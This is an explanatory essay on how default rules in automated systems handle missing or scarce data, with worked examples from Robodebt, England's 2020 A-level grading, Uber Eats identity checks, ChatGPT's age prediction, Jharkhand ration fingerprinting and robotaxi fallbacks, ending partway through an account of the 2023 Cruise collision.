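Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications a week and passes on 75 of them to a reviewer who can handle 100 a week. Cases then take an average of 1/25 of a week to be decided, including the wait, or 1.6 hours in a 40-hour week. If a stricter trigger passes on 95 cases, about a quarter more, the average rises fivefold to 8 hours. A seemingly cautious change can therefore cause long delays, mostly for the groups with the highest deferral rates.

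Limited capacity can also affect what people decide. Allegheny staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this is because the agency investigates as many cases as it has resources for. If so, investigating one more family means not investigating another.

Reviewers also differ from one another. A model normally gives identical files the same answer, but a human decision can depend on who reviews the file, as it does when loan officers have wide discretion. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior hotline staff were far more likely to investigate than less experienced colleagues, even when the cases had similar scores and other features. At the invented lender, members of group B are six times as likely as members of group A to have their outcome depend on which reviewer gets the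 file.

A shared score may reduce these differences. Rittenhouse and colleagues looked at 29 staff members who had handled at least 20 reports both before and after the tool arrived, and found that their racial gaps varied less afterwards. Discussion with colleagues may help too. Cheng and colleagues saw supervisors talk through reports they were unsure about, but this was informal, so not every uncertain report got a second opinion.

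Scores help make decisions more consistent, so withholding them when data are thin removes that help from the cases with the least information. In Allegheny, for example, 7.5% of reports had no score. De-Arteaga and colleagues left these reports out of their analysis, so it is unclear whether decisions about those families varied more than decisions about the rest.

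## Default rules for missing or scarce data

A default rule fills in missing facts with an assumption, so the result no longer depends on which reviewer picks up the file. A lender that refuses everyone without a credit score assumes that they are all bad risks, and a driverless car that stops whenever it is unsure assumes that stopping is safe. People who don't fit the assumption get a wrong answer, which may hurt or help them, unless they can prove that they are different.

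Australia's Robodebt scheme and England's A-level grading in 2020 both used default rules on a national scale. Both systems were automated, but neither used machine learning. Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic, and the English exam regulator used statistical tables of past results. Scarce data exposed people to false debts in Australia, but in England it shielded students from a statistical model that was harsher than their teachers. The groups that gained or lost were defined by steady or uneven pay in Australia and by type of school in England, rather than by demographics.

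### Income averaging in Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the report of a public inquiry, describes its purpose as recovering supposed benefit overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the department's payments service, and the tax office had a record of their income for the whole year. The scheme combined the two records in four steps:

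1. A computer compared the earnings that a person had reported while on benefits with the person's tax record.
2. If the records disagreed, the department asked the person to explain the difference.
3. If the difference remained unexplained, the system divided the annual income by 26 and assumed that the person had earned this amount every fortnight.
4. The system recalculated the person's benefits using the average and treated any excess payment as a debt.

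When Services Australia had no explanation for a discrepancy, its default rule was to assume steady pay. The agency's staff guide, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, confirms that it averaged income in these cases.

Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar a person earns above A$150 that fortnight. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on the benefit with no pay. The person truthfully reports no earnings while on the benefit and owes nothing.

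The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, so averaging puts A$1,000 in every fortnight. The system then calculates a debt of

*13 × 50% × (A$1,000 − A$150) = 13 × A$425 = A$5,525*

Other people could have the same tax record and also report no earnings during 13 fortnights on the benefit, but owe very different amounts.

| When the person earned the A$26,000 | Real overpayment | Debt under averaging |
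|---|---|---|
| A$2,000 a fortnight, all before claiming | A$0 | A$5,525 |
| A$1,000 a fortnight, all year | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |
| A$2,000 a fortnight, all while claiming | A$7,800 | A$5,525 |

Averaging gives the right answer only for the person with steady pay. It overcharges the honest claimant and undercharges the person who hid the most income. The uncertainty is epistemic, because payslips would show which case applies.

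The trigger also tended to flag people who did not fit the assumption. Someone who was on a benefit all year and reported all their income should have had matching totals. The honest claimant in the example has a discrepancy of A$26,000 only because they had a job before claiming.

### Who had uneven pay

Very few people who had earnings while on benefits had a stable income. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher, analysed government data for the Royal Commission and summarised the results in an Austaxpolicy article. Fewer than 3% of earners on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year. The share was about 5% for earners on Newstart (the main unemployment benefit) or Austudy (a benefit for students), and 5% to 10% for those on parenting payments.

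More than 90% of people whose income varied had periods when it differed from their average by over A$100 a fortnight, and more than 80% had periods when the difference was over A$200. In the invented case, an average that is A$200 too high in every fortnight on the benefit would add A$1,300 to the debt over 13 fortnights.

Many people also received benefits for only part of the year. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of the 2015–16 financial year, but nearly 1.2 million received it at some point that year. Students were especially likely to receive benefits for only part of a tax year, because Australia's academic year starts halfway through it.

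Whiteford points out that governments had encouraged this pattern of work. Since 1980, parliament had changed social security law more than 20 times to get people on benefits to take part-time and casual jobs. A claimant who took such work was less likely to fit the default rule than one who did no paid work.

### The burden of proof

An agency that claims a debt normally has to show that the person owes it. Under Robodebt, the department needed only an unexplained discrepancy to claim a debt, and the person then had to find payslips to disprove it.

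Deanna Amato, who brought a test case against the scheme, had worked full-time for half of a tax year and then claimed Austudy for the other half, much like the honest claimant in the example. Victoria Legal Aid, which acted for her, says the department sent its letters to an old address. When she did not reply, the department averaged her income, calculated a debt of A$2,754, added a penalty and seized her tax refund. She had not replied because she had moved house and did not know about the debt, but the system treated her as though she had no explanation to give.

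The department already had her fortnightly earnings reports, which were some evidence in her favour. Victoria Legal Aid argued in the case that the department could also have asked her employer for records before claiming the debt. Payroll records would probably have settled the matter with little burden on her.

In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful. According to the court's orders, quoted in the Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, there was "no probative material" to support the assumption that she earned the same amount in each of the 26 fortnights. Adding the 10% penalty and taking her tax refund were also unlawful.

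Even people who received the letters could struggle to answer them. Disputing a debt from 2010–11 might require payslips more than five years old from an employer that had since closed. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) cites the Royal Commission's observation that most recipients cannot disprove a debt because their old records are unavailable. The Commission recommended that the government stop pursuing overpayments more than six years old.

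The same article describes income apportionment, a related practice that Centrelink used from the early 1990s until 2020. When a person's pay cycle did not match the fortnightly reporting periods, staff spread their payslip income across days outside the legal period. This method used far better data than Robodebt did, but in an internal sample, Centrelink had still overcharged 64% of people with these debts and undercharged 29%.

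In a 2025 test case, *Chaplin*, the Federal Court approved a method for recalculating apportionment debts. Two of the three judges suggested that the burden of proof could shift to the recipient when an overpayment seemed to result from "wrongdoing", which could include accidental under-reporting, according to the University of Sydney article. The third judge objected to recovering money without evidence that the person owed it. The risk is that an agency could wait until records have disappeared and then benefit from their absence.

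### The scale of Robodebt and the Commission's findings

The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Some of these people may have received too much, but the government cancelled every debt that involved averaging instead of working out who owed what. The total is therefore a better measure of how many people the default rule reached than of how often it was wrong.

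The Robodebt Royal Commission found that the department's use of averaging gave inaccurate results and did not follow the income rules in social security law. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept using averaged income as the sole basis for debts until November 2019. In his statement as prime minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the Commission's verdict that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

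AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that some people fell into extreme debt, went without food or died by suicide because of the scheme. In September 2026 the government was preparing to exempt compensation from tax and income tests. About 125,000 people are due to share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, before the end of the year.

### How England graded students without exams

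In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. These included A-levels, which most students in England take at 18 and which universities use to choose applicants. Teachers instead submitted the grade they thought each student would have received and ranked the students in each subject from strongest to weakest.

Teachers tended to grade optimistically. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a report by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, shows that their grades would have raised the share at A or above from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%. Some schools were also more generous than others. Ofqual therefore built a statistical model to *standardise* the grades, or bring them to a common standard across schools.

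For a large group, the model started with the distribution of grades that the school's previous students had received in the subject. It adjusted this distribution if the current students had done better or worse than those earlier students in the exams they took at 16. It then assigned the grades in the order that teachers had ranked the students. The grades that teachers had proposed had no effect.

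This model was based on the assumption that a school's students would do about as well as similar students there had done in the past. That assumption did not fit a brilliant student at a school that had never produced a top grade.

### The rule for small groups

Past results are a poor guide when there are few of them. Suppose a quarter of a school's music students would get an A or better in the long run. The observed share would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points among 100 past students and about 22 points among four. With so few students, one unusually strong or weak year could determine the grades of all later students.

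Ofqual therefore gave more weight to the teachers' grades as groups became smaller. It measured the size of a group by the *harmonic mean* of this year's entrants and those in the past data:

*n = 2 × current entrants × past entrants ÷ (current entrants + past entrants)*

If *n* was 5 or less, students kept their teachers' grades. If it was 15 or more, the model decided. In between, the weight on the teachers' grades was

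*(15 − n) ÷ 10*

The teachers' proposed grades and the model's predictions counted equally for a group with *n* = 10. If the teachers proposed an A or better for 40% of students and the model predicted 20%, the blend was 30%.

The rule depended on a school's past entries as well as its current class size, though news reports often described it in terms of class size. A school with 20 students this year and only four in its past data had an *n* of 6.7, so its teachers' grades got 83% of the weight. At a school with no past data in a subject, the students kept their teachers' grades.

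Ofqual chose the cut-offs of 5 and 15 after testing alternatives on 2019 data, in a simulation where teachers moved 30% of students up a grade. The chosen cut-offs raised the share of A-level grades at A or above by 0.89 percentage points. Cut-offs of 1 and 10 raised it by 0.43 points, and cut-offs of 10 and 20 by 1.51. Lower cut-offs would have reduced the leniency but left more students with grades based on almost no data.

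The regulator could have offset the leniency by lowering grades in larger groups. It decided against this because it would have penalized students in those groups for the generosity of teachers elsewhere. Students in large groups were still worse off relative to those in small groups, which mattered when they competed for the same university places.

Unlike Australia's Robodebt, the English system fell back on evidence about the individual. When it lacked a school's past results, it relied on the teacher's judgment instead. Robodebt replaced a person's fortnightly earnings reports with an average of their annual income when it lacked an explanation.

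The English rule protected students only if their teachers were generous. A student in a small group with a strict teacher lost the chance of an upward correction, although the model rarely made one. Across all A-level entries, it lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades and raised 2.2%, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

### Which subjects and schools gained

The rule's effect is clearest when the results are broken down by subject. The table compares the share of grades at A or above with the share predicted from the regulator's national statistics, using figures from Ofqual's first report.

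| Subject | Schools where students kept teachers' grades | Grades at A or above, compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Latin | 72.4% | +19.7 points |
| Music | 68.9% | +17.5 points |
| German | 69.7% | +15.8 points |
| Further maths | 38.4% | +6.3 points |
| Maths | 9.1% | +0.4 points |
| Psychology | 8.3% | +0.5 points |

Among students who took both maths and further maths, a difference between the two grades cannot come from one subject having stronger students. In 2019, 73.3% of these students got a higher grade in maths than in further maths, but in 2020 only 57.4% did. Further maths groups were smaller, so the same student was more likely to keep a teacher's optimistic grade in that subject.

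Private schools often have small A-level groups. FFT Education Datalab (2020), an education research team, estimated from 2019 data that about one in ten A-level entries at private schools was in a subject with five or fewer entrants at the school, and about two-fifths were in subjects with 15 or fewer. Channel 4 News' *Did England exam system favour private schools* (2020) reports the team's estimates of average group size, which were 9.4 at private schools, 11 at state schools run by local authorities and 33 at sixth-form and further education colleges.

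The next table, from Ofqual's December analysis, shows the share of A-level grades at A or above. "Standardised" grades are those students received on results day, including the teachers' grades that small groups kept. "Final" grades replaced them a few days later, and nearly all were the teachers' own.

| Type of school | 2019 | 2020, standardised | 2020, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
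| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.3% | 48.7% |
| Academy | 23.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% |
| Comprehensive or middle | 19.5% | 22.1% | 32.7% |
| Sixth-form college | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |
| Further education college | 12.3% | 13.7% | 23.9% |

Under standardisation, the share rose by 5.4 points at private schools, 2.7 at comprehensives and only 0.2 at sixth-form colleges. Ofqual's results-day figures, which covered a slightly different set of schools, showed a 4.7-point rise at private schools.

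FFT Education Datalab's working hypothesis was that small groups explained most of the private schools' gain, though it said stronger students or different subject choices could also have contributed. The entry figures are consistent with this hypothesis: 8.3% of entries at private schools were in groups small enough to keep their teachers' grades outright, compared with only 0.6% at sixth-form colleges.

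The rule explains less of the contrast with comprehensives. At comprehensives, 5.4% of entries kept their teachers' grades outright, and FFT Education Datalab found that local-authority schools had about as many entries in groups of 15 or fewer as private schools did. If blended grades gave teachers' grades half the weight on average, and teachers were equally generous in groups of all sizes, the rule would have added about four points at private schools and three at comprehensives. By this rough calculation, the rule accounts for most of the rise at each type of school, but less than a third of the 2.7-point difference between them.

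The comparison also depends on the measure. Relative to where they started, private schools and comprehensives both increased their share of top grades by about an eighth. Sixth-form colleges increased theirs by about 1%, so they fell behind on either measure.

By Ofqual's count, about three-quarters of the entries that kept their teachers' grades outright under the rule came from schools and colleges that were not private. Channel 4 News notes that the rule also covered special schools, new schools and students taking unusual subjects, and that full standardisation could have treated them unfairly.

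### Whether standardising helped poorer students

Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, defended the system before MPs in September 2020. In the hearing transcript, the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020), he accepts that private schools gained an advantage because small groups could not be standardised. But he argues that standardising was still better for poorer students than not standardising, and that it reduced private schools' overall advantage.

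The figures by school type support his second point if the alternative is teachers' grades for everyone. The gap in top grades between private schools and comprehensives was 26.6 points with standardised grades and 27.7 with final grades. Between private schools and sixth-form colleges, it was 26.7 and 28.9 points. However, both gaps were wider under either system than in 2019, when they were 23.8 and 21.4 points.

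School type is only a rough guide to family income. At the hearing, the committee's chair, Robert Halfon, cited government figures showing that the model had lowered the share of grades at C and above by 10.42 points for students from poorer backgrounds and by 8.34 points for those from richer ones. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) also shows larger cuts for poorer students at lower grades, but the reverse pattern at A and A*.

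A larger cut does not prove that the resulting grades were unfair, because the teachers' grades may have been further above what the students would have achieved in an exam. Ofqual's Michelle Meadows told the committee that the final grade mattered most. She said that changes in results for different social and ethnic groups were very similar to the small changes of earlier years. Comparing final results with earlier years is a better test than comparing the size of the cuts, but it treats the gaps in earlier exam results as the standard.

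The model also relied on teachers to rank their students. The Education Policy Institute (2020), a research organisation, warned that teachers' bias could affect these rankings and said Ofqual's assurances needed further scrutiny. Standardisation could correct for a school that graded everyone too generously, but not for a teacher who ranked students from poorer families too low.

In its December analysis, Ofqual reported no evidence that either the standardised or the final grades were systematically biased against disadvantaged students or those with legally protected characteristics, such as ethnicity. However, Ofqual had designed the system itself, and its analysis covered group averages, so individuals could still get badly wrong grades. One MP at the hearing said Ofqual had expected problems for about 0.2% of young people (high-achieving students at low-performing schools). That would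 be about 550 of the 274,567 A-level students.

Ofqual planned to correct such cases through appeals. Taylor told MPs that identifying them reliably required human judgment, and that legal advice had warned against adding arbitrary rules in advance. As with the people who received false debts in Australia, the system would apply its assumption to these students first, and any correction would come only after someone challenged the result.

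Tes (2020), an education news outlet, quotes Taylor's written statement that Ofqual knew about the advantage to private schools but was "unable to find a solution". On results day, Ofqual told the Department for Education that it lacked the capacity to analyse the results school by school.

### The replacement of the grades

Students received their standardised grades on 13 August 2020. The government had just promised that they could appeal if they had done better in a mock exam, but few had taken a full set of papers under exam conditions. Taylor told the House of Commons Education Committee that this route looked likely, in effect, to give 85% to 90% of students their teachers' grades. A small number would miss out because they lacked the mock results needed to use it.

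Ofqual published rules for these appeals on Saturday 15 August and withdrew them that night after the education secretary objected. By Sunday evening it had decided to abandon standardisation, and on Monday it announced that students would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the standardised one. For 97.8% of A-level entries, this was the teacher's grade.

Nearly everyone then received the treatment that Ofqual had reserved for small groups. Students in the smallest groups mostly kept their grades while others caught up, so the rule's relative advantage disappeared. Private schools still had a larger rise in top grades since 2019, at 17.1 points, than any main type of state school or college. Ofqual attributes such differences partly to where students usually fall on the grade scale. Private schools have many students near the A boundary, whereas further education colleges have more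 in the middle. At grade C or above, the colleges gained 16.3 points and private schools gained 8.6.

The change did little for *private candidates*, who enter exams without being regular students at a school and are often adults. Schools usually had too little evidence of their work to propose a grade, so these candidates had no teacher's grade to fall back on. Tes reports that only 3,300 of them received A-level grades that summer. The rest had to wait for exams in the autumn.

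## Identity and age checks that fail

The private candidates of 2020 got no A-level grade because they lacked the only kind of evidence the fallback accepted. Identity and age checks can exclude people in the same way. An automated check passes most people within seconds, but anyone it cannot confirm must show a document, send another picture, wait for a human review, or accept a restricted service.

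The harm depends largely on how easily people can use that second route. Among people who are honest about who they are,

*share wrongly shut out = share who fail the check × share of those who cannot complete the second route*

Suppose a check wrongly fails 2% of group A and 4% of group B. Of those who fail, 5% in A and 30% in B cannot complete the fallback, perhaps because fewer people in B have a valid passport. The system then shuts out 0.1% of A and 1.2% of B. People in B are twice as likely as people in A to fail the check wrongly but twelve times as likely to be shut out, so an audit of the check alone would miss most of the disparity.

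### A courier locked out of Uber Eats

Pa Edrissa Manjang, who is Black and of African descent, began delivering food for Uber Eats in November 2019. The app later started asking couriers for selfies, which Uber compared with their profile photos to stop people from working on someone else's account. Uber closed Manjang's account on 30 April 2021. He brought a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation (being treated worse for complaining about discrimination). The case settled before trial, so no tribunal decided whether the checks were discriminatory.

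Uber's description of the process appears in Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022), a preliminary ruling:

1. The courier takes a selfie and chooses a computer check or a human one. The computer check uses facial-recognition software from Microsoft, which is machine learning.
2. If the computer finds no match, the selfie goes to three human reviewers.
3. In a human review, the courier fails if at least two of the three reviewers decide that the selfie does not match, or that it is a photo of a photo.
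4. After a first failure, Uber asks whether the courier was using a substitute. A second failure at any later time closes the account, unless the courier wins an appeal.

On this account, the software could not fail anyone on its own. Uber's records list 43 checks of Manjang between September 2020 and April 2021. He chose software review for 36 and passed them all. He chose human review for seven and failed one, on 1 December 2020. This is too little data to show that the reviewers were worse than the software. If the single failure had been equally likely to occur in any of the 43 checks, there was a 16% chance that it would occur in one of the seven reviewed by humans.

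The December failure mattered five months later because of a separate, fixed rule, which Uber explained only after the first hearing. According to Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023), Uber said its system closed an account after four suspicious logins plus one past failed check. A login counted as suspicious when a change of device, along with the places and times, suggested that two people might be sharing the account. The judge called the decision to close the account automated, but Uber argued that it was not fully automated because people had judged the December selfie.

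Manjang complained the same night that the algorithm seemed to be racist, and then asked for a human to look at his photos. Support staff replied that the decision stood because of "continued mismatches". Uber later accepted that nobody had passed his complaint to the team that should have handled it, and blamed human error. The staff who answered him had no access to the records of his checks.

Uber restored his account on 16 September 2021, after 139 days. It said it could no longer view the December selfie, for privacy reasons, and so could not confirm the failure. This time it gave him the benefit of the doubt, which it had not done in April. Staff later recovered the picture and decided that it was dark but probably did show him.

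Manjang originally claimed that facial-recognition software makes more mistakes with people from ethnic minorities and that Uber had closed his account without a human review. Microsoft had previously admitted that its software works less well for these groups, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. Uber's records, if complete, show that the software passed Manjang every time. His lawyers argued that the records were incomplete because they left out selfies that the app had made him retake. Uber's witness replied that those checks had not worked and did not affect a courier's account.

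After Uber blamed a human reviewer, Manjang added an alternative claim that human checks also disadvantaged Black couriers, because people can find it harder to recognise faces of another race. He also alleged that Uber asked him for more checks than it asked of white colleagues, which Uber called "pure speculation".

In 2022, the Employment Tribunals judge refused Uber's request to throw the case out, calling the records of the checks "only one piece of the puzzle", and largely confirmed that decision in 2023. These rulings allowed the claim to go to a full hearing but did not decide whether it was right. The hearing was due in November 2024, but the parties settled in March 2024 with no admission of liability, according to Ali-Adib (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*. Uber told The Sunday Post that automated facial verification was not the reason Manjang lost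 access.

Because failures stay on a courier's record, even a small difference in error rates between groups could lead to a large difference in account closures under a process like this. Suppose a genuine courier takes 43 checks, each with an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing, and two failures are enough to close the account. The chance of at least two failures is about 7%. For a group with a 2% error rate, it is about 21%. These error rates are invented, and neither ruling gives real ones by race.

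Uber's process included a human review and an appeal, but Manjang could not reach the people who ran the appeal. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) criticises the lack of an effective route to challenge the decision in its press release *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. The commission and a drivers' union paid for the case, and Manjang said he could not have brought it without such help. Ali-Adib, a solicitor at the commission, notes that these cases may need costly technical experts and that employment tribunals do not award costs to the winner. A courier who has just lost an income would struggle to pay these costs.

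### ChatGPT's under-18 default

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) announced that the company would treat users of its chatbot as under 18 if it was not confident about their age or had incomplete information, and would give adults ways to prove their age. OpenAI began rolling out the system in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that a model estimates age from signals such as how long an account has existed, when the person is active and what age they have stated. New accounts offer little of this information, so adults who have just joined may be more likely to be treated as under 18.

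The rule is meant to protect children. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, and says ID checks compromise adults' privacy but are worth it. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT could ask to see your ID* reports that OpenAI was under pressure at the time from the family of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide.

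A version of Chow's rule shows what this priority means for adults. Suppose that treating a child as an adult does *k* times as much harm as treating an adult as a child. The system should then restrict an account when

*probability that the user is under 18 > 1 / (1 + k)*

If *k* is 19, the threshold is 5%. Among users right at that threshold, 19 out of 20 are adults, and the system restricts them all. This can still be the right policy if adults can prove their age in a minute, because the harm to each of them is then small. The harm is larger and lasts longer for an adult who cannot prove their age, but the system applies the same threshold.

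OpenAI relaunched the restricted version in August 2026 with *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It is still a working chatbot, but it limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay and content about extreme dieting, among other things, and shows no ads. Some adults placed in it would hardly notice, but others would lose something they need. Altman's example of treating adults like adults is helping a writer with a story that depicts a suicide. He wrote that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with users under 18, even for creative writing, so a novelist whom the system mistakes for a teenager would lose that help.

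An adult placed in teen mode can get out by verifying their age with Persona, an outside identity-checking company. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. The ID must be valid and show the person's full name, date of birth and photo. Persona commonly accepts passports, driving licences, national ID cards and residency permits, among other documents. Someone who cannot take a selfie can use an ID instead. An adult whose passport has expired may be unable to leave teen mode if their selfie does not confirm their age.

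Some adults may be unable to attempt verification at all. In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly placed users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. According to its current help page, verification is not available on every account, and a fault in the mobile apps displays the option even to people who cannot use it. Adults whom an updated prediction has moved out of the adult version can verify at any time, but others have to check whether their account offers it. An adult whom the system has treated as a teenager from the start could therefore have a valid passport but no way to submit it.

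Verification also requires people to give up some privacy. Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction, but these limits may not satisfy everyone. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who object to handing over more personal details because a chatbot has misjudged them. Someone who uses the chatbot because they have good reasons to keep their identity private has to choose between that privacy and the chatbot.

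This caution doesn't protect every child, because the system misses some. At times it misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. With about 100 million underage users a week, that rate would leave roughly 12 million without the teen protections. OpenAI's announcements include no matching figure for adults wrongly placed in teen mode, so outsiders can't tell how many adults the system restricts for each child it protects.

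The default also protects children only as well as teen mode does. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports tests by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group where he works. Testers posed as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent and talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour, but the parent got no alert. Some other safeguards worked.

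### Estimating age from a face

The selfie route adds a second source of error. OpenAI receives an "age prediction" from some checks, so Persona apparently estimates some people's age from their face. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that do this. It found that accuracy depends on gender, region of birth, age and image quality, and on how these combine, and that no single algorithm is best. OpenAI does not identify the selfie check's algorithm on its help page, so NIST's results can only suggest where the check might make errors.

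One common use of age estimation is "Challenge 25", in which anyone who looks younger than 25 has to show ID even though the legal age is lower. The margin catches minors who look old for their age, but even a perfect algorithm would send every 22-year-old to the fallback ID check. On the NIST results pages, a false positive is a person below the challenge age whom the algorithm judges to have reached it, and a false negative is the reverse. NIST also counts images for which an algorithm produces no estimate. People in those images would need another way to prove their age even if every estimate were accurate.

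Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest false positive rate for Challenge 25 in one of NIST's periodic updates was 1.7%, give or take a percentage point. Average errors and demographic gaps were both shrinking among the newest algorithms at the time. These gains help people whom older algorithms misjudged, as long as companies switch to the newer ones.

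A low false positive rate does not show how many adults must find an ID. The next table uses invented numbers for four demographic groups. Errors in each group are normally distributed, and the algorithm passes anyone whose estimated age is 25 or older.

| The algorithm's estimates for the group | 27-year-olds who must show ID | 17-year-olds who pass without ID |
|---|---|---|
| Right on average, standard deviation 3 years | 25% | 0.4% |
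| 2 years too young on average, same spread | 50% | 0.04% |
| 2 years too old on average, same spread | 9% | 2.3% |
| Right on average, standard deviation 5 years | 34% | 5.5% |

If the algorithm underestimates a group's ages, more of its adults wrongly fail the check, while its teenagers are better protected. Overestimating has the opposite effect. A wider spread of errors, which poor images might cause, is worse for both adults and teenagers. Two groups with the same average error in years can therefore have quite different problems, depending on the direction of the error. An operator who moves the threshold for everyone can reduce one kind of mistake only by increasing the other.

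Half of the adults in the second row must show ID. This is a brief nuisance for those with a passport to hand, but those without ID fail a check that they would probably have passed if the algorithm were as accurate on their faces as it is on other people's.

### Fingerprints and food rations in Jharkhand

The accounts from Uber and OpenAI do not show how many genuine users lost access or what they lost as a result. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar measured such losses in a setting without AI. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020) reports their randomised experiment in the Indian state of Jharkhand, which covered 15 million people entitled to subsidised food. They compared areas that required biometric proof of identity from people collecting rations with areas that had not yet introduced the requirement. The requirement was meant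 to reduce *leakage*, food that the government supplies but the intended households never receive.

The ID requirement did not reduce leakage by itself, and it slightly raised the average household's cost of collecting food. The loss of benefits fell on people who had not previously registered an ID, who received 10% less in value. Better fingerprint matching would not have helped them, because the system had no record of their fingerprints.

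The state later began using records of verified transactions to decide how much food to send out. Leakage then fell a great deal, but so did the benefits households received. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because it relies on the timing of the reform rather than random assignment.

Savings from stricter checks can therefore be misleading. Suppose the government sends a village 100 kilos of grain, of which households receive 80 and 20 are lost to leakage. After a reform it sends 75, of which households receive 70 and 5 are lost. The government has saved 25 kilos, but 10 of those used to reach households.

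## Self-driving cars that stop or ask for help

Someone who fails an identity check knows it and can try to challenge the result. But a driverless car's fallback often affects people who have never dealt with the company, such as a pedestrian, the driver behind or a fire crew trying to get past. In this section, "groups" means these road users, not demographic groups.

Driverless cars use machine learning to recognise objects and predict how they will move, but they lack data on rare events. As Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, expands to 15 US cities and beyond, its cars keep meeting situations for which they have no prepared response, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

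### Stopping, pulling over and asking

A car in traffic can't put off a decision the way a lender can leave an application in a queue, because even standing still is an action. One fallback is a *default manoeuvre*, such as stopping in the lane or pulling over. Engineers call the intended result a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, this only means a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, so some other action might be safer.

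Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), chose how a car should respond to a technical fault based on how well the car could still drive. The table summarises its scheme, as the engineering firm Exponent describes it in a report filed by Cruise (2024).

| Level | State of the car | Default manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Keep working until the end of the shift |
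| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
| 3 | Fault that puts driving ability at risk | Pull over to a safe place |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually while steering clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

At level 5, the car is most likely to end up in other people's way.

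The other fallback is to defer to a remote worker. Waymo's "fleet response" agents answer questions from its cars, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). This works only if the car sends a question and somebody is free to answer it.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car waited at a red light in San Francisco next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, where a woman was crossing against the signal. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her. They come from Exponent's analysis, except the time when the remote workers connected, which Koopman took from other parts of the company's report.

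| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's, where she then pauses |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking |
| −0.8 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's computer sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her |
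| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote workers connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The car registers a fault in its wheel rotation and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The Nissan's driver fled. The fire department said the woman had multiple traumatic injuries.

Cruise's software chose a default manoeuvre according to how serious a collision seemed. This impact was frontal, so the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. But just before the impact, its laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car and recorded a less serious side impact, for which the default was to stop in the outermost lane.

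The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. Either a correct reading of the impact or a correct map would probably have kept the car still. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash.

The car had lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but this made no difference because, after a collision, the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a possible person. The car moved off even though its rules treated the collision as one that might have involved a person.

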